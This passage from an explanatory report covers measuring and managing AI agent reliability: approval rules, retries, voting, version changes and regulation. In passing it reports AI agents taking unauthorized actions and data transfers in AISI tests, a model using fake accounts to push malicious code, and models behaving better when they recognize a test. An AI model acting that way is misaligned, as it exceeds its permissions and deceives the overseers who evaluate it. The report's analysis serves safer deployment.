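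### Whether to require approval

Suppose that reviewing a task costs $1 and that reviewers catch 90% of errors. In the earlier example with 200 cheap errors, review prevents 18 cents of losses per task, so it isn't worth the cost. With the two $100,000 errors, it prevents about $18 of losses per task, so it is. The error rate is 2% in both cases, and the decision changes only because the errors are more severe.

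Requiring approval also makes an agent's unpredictability more tolerable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. Approval helps only if the reviewer notices the errors, and reviewers often miss them.

A firm can use different rules for different tasks. It could let the agent pay refunds of up to $500 and require approval for anything larger, regardless of the agent's confidence. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules with separate software that the agent can't switch off, since instructions alone may not restrain it. If the firm instead uses the agent's confidence to decide which cases go to reviewers, it first needs to know the AUROC of that confidence on the firm's own requests.

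The speed of detection matters too, because an unattended agent can keep doing harm until someone notices. In AISI's July tests, the unauthorized activity began on July 25, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, so stopping each run at its first unauthorized action would have prevented nine of them.

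### When retries help

Retries help only if success can be detected and failed attempts can be undone. Suppose a program checks each result, accepting every correct one and 10% of wrong ones. The agent retries after each rejection, up to three attempts in total. The check's mistakes are independent. Systems A and B both have 80% accuracy.

| Final result | Either system, one attempt | System A, up to three | System B, up to three |
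|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% | 97.0% |
| Wrong but accepted | 2% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Nothing accepted | 18% | 14.6% | 0.6% |

Retries fix most of B's failures but none of A's. For A, they give the check more chances to accept a wrong answer, so accepted errors nearly triple. B's results are also below its pass@3 of 99.2%, which assumes a perfect check.

An agent that has already sent a payment can't simply try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of paying the wrong account, three attempts can nearly triple that risk. Pan and colleagues therefore add recoverability to the usual reliability measures, which covers how quickly operators detect and repair a failure and how often they manage to undo it. They also list uncontrolled retries as a type of failure. Before allowing retries, a firm should check that undoing an attempt restores the customer's account, the booking and anything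 else the agent changed.

### When voting helps

Voting also requires several attempts, but it doesn't require a way to check which answer is right. The agent must produce all its answers before acting on any of them. Voting helps on items where the correct answer is the most common one, so a firm needs to know the error rate on individual items and how often the wrong answers match.

How much majority voting reduces severe errors depends on whether they recur across runs of the same task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making the same severe error on every run. If its runs are independent, a majority of five runs will make that error on about one in 100,000 tasks. If the agent instead always makes the error on the same 1% of tasks, voting leaves the rate at 1%. Two agents that make severe errors equally often on single runs can therefore have severe error rates that differ a thousandfold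 after voting.

### Excluding some inputs

Excluding inputs works when failures cluster in a group that the firm can recognize in advance. Suppose 8% of requests concern gift cards and the agent gets 75% of those wrong, which accounts for six percentage points of its 10% error rate. If staff handle the gift card requests, the agent's error rate on the rest falls to 4.3%. If the errors were spread evenly, excluding the same share of requests would leave the rate at 10%. If the firm found the group by searching past errors, it should confirm the pattern on new requests before excluding them.

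It may also make sense to exclude a group with few errors if those errors are expensive. Limiting what the agent can do is simpler still. If the agent can't pay out more than $500 per payment, 200 wrong payments can't cost more than $100,000. The limit holds even for failures no test has found, so it is the best protection against rare severe errors whose cost the firm can cap this way.

### Replacing a version

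A small gain in accuracy can hide expensive new errors. Suppose a new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors in 1,000 requests and makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, and churn in correctness is 5%. If the 30 old errors cost $10 each and one of the new ones costs $5,000, the new version is worse despite its higher accuracy. Reviewers would find the $5,000 error by reading the 50 changed decisions, but not by comparing the two accuracy scores.

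Replacing a system with a new version also makes the old evidence less useful. Pan and colleagues ask operators to record every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool and to retest whatever the change could affect. If the old version completed 30,000 tasks without a severe failure, that record gives no direct upper bound on the new version's failure rate. A firm can gather new evidence by giving the new version a small share of requests at first and keeping the old one ready to take over.

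### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so providers should check which date applies.

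The article sets no minimum score for repeated runs. It covers whether accuracy and robustness hold up over time, which differs from outcome consistency. System B might satisfy it as easily as System A, because accuracy can stay at 80% even if individual customers get different answers on different days.

NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary and concerns how organizations manage risk. Pan and colleagues describe the four functions of its AI Risk Management Framework. An organization assigns responsibility, describes the system's context of use, measures the risks, and acts on the results. TEVV-Athlon, a 2026 draft from NIST, adds a method for designing tests. The tester states the objective, builds an evaluation for the particular context, takes the measurements, and questions the evidence. This approach suits the measures described here because their values often change with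 the task, but it leaves each organization to decide how consistent a system must be.

### The missing link to losses

Setting a sound minimum score requires evidence that links scores to harm in use, but *ERRORQUAKE* and the Princeton study report only test results. To help provide this evidence, Pan and colleagues propose public registries that include the amount of use, such as hours of work or number of tool calls.

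A study that linked scores to severe failures would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 tasks per system. A large retailer handles enough refund requests to compare two agents this way, if it assigned the requests to them at random. A small firm would have to pool its records with those of other firms.

### Will developers game the thresholds?

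If regulators or buyers set a minimum score, developers will have a reason to raise the score without fixing the failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own measures. Outcome consistency would be easy to manipulate. The seller of System B could store the system's first answer to each request and return it whenever the request came up again. The consistency score would rise to 1 while accuracy stayed at 80%, and customers would lose the benefit of retries and voting. Wang similarly warns that a developer could keep the error rate low while failures become rarer but more severe.

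Changing the test makes some of these tricks harder. Rewording the requests could expose stored answers, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks instead of reusing a fixed set. New tasks don't solve the problem if a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations of the July incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behavior in such a run deserves less weight, because the model may act differently in a situation it treats as real.

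Buyers can also set thresholds on tests that sellers never see. A seller can't tune a model to a firm's past refund requests without access to them, and random audits of real decisions measure how the agent behaves on the job. Using several measures also helps, because storing answers raises consistency but not accuracy. The objection that sellers will game a measure applies to accuracy too, which developers already have reasons to inflate, so it doesn't justify going back to a single score. If a seller advertises a consistency of 0.95 and the firm measures 0.60 on its own requests with the same number of runs, the firm should base its decision on the 0.60.
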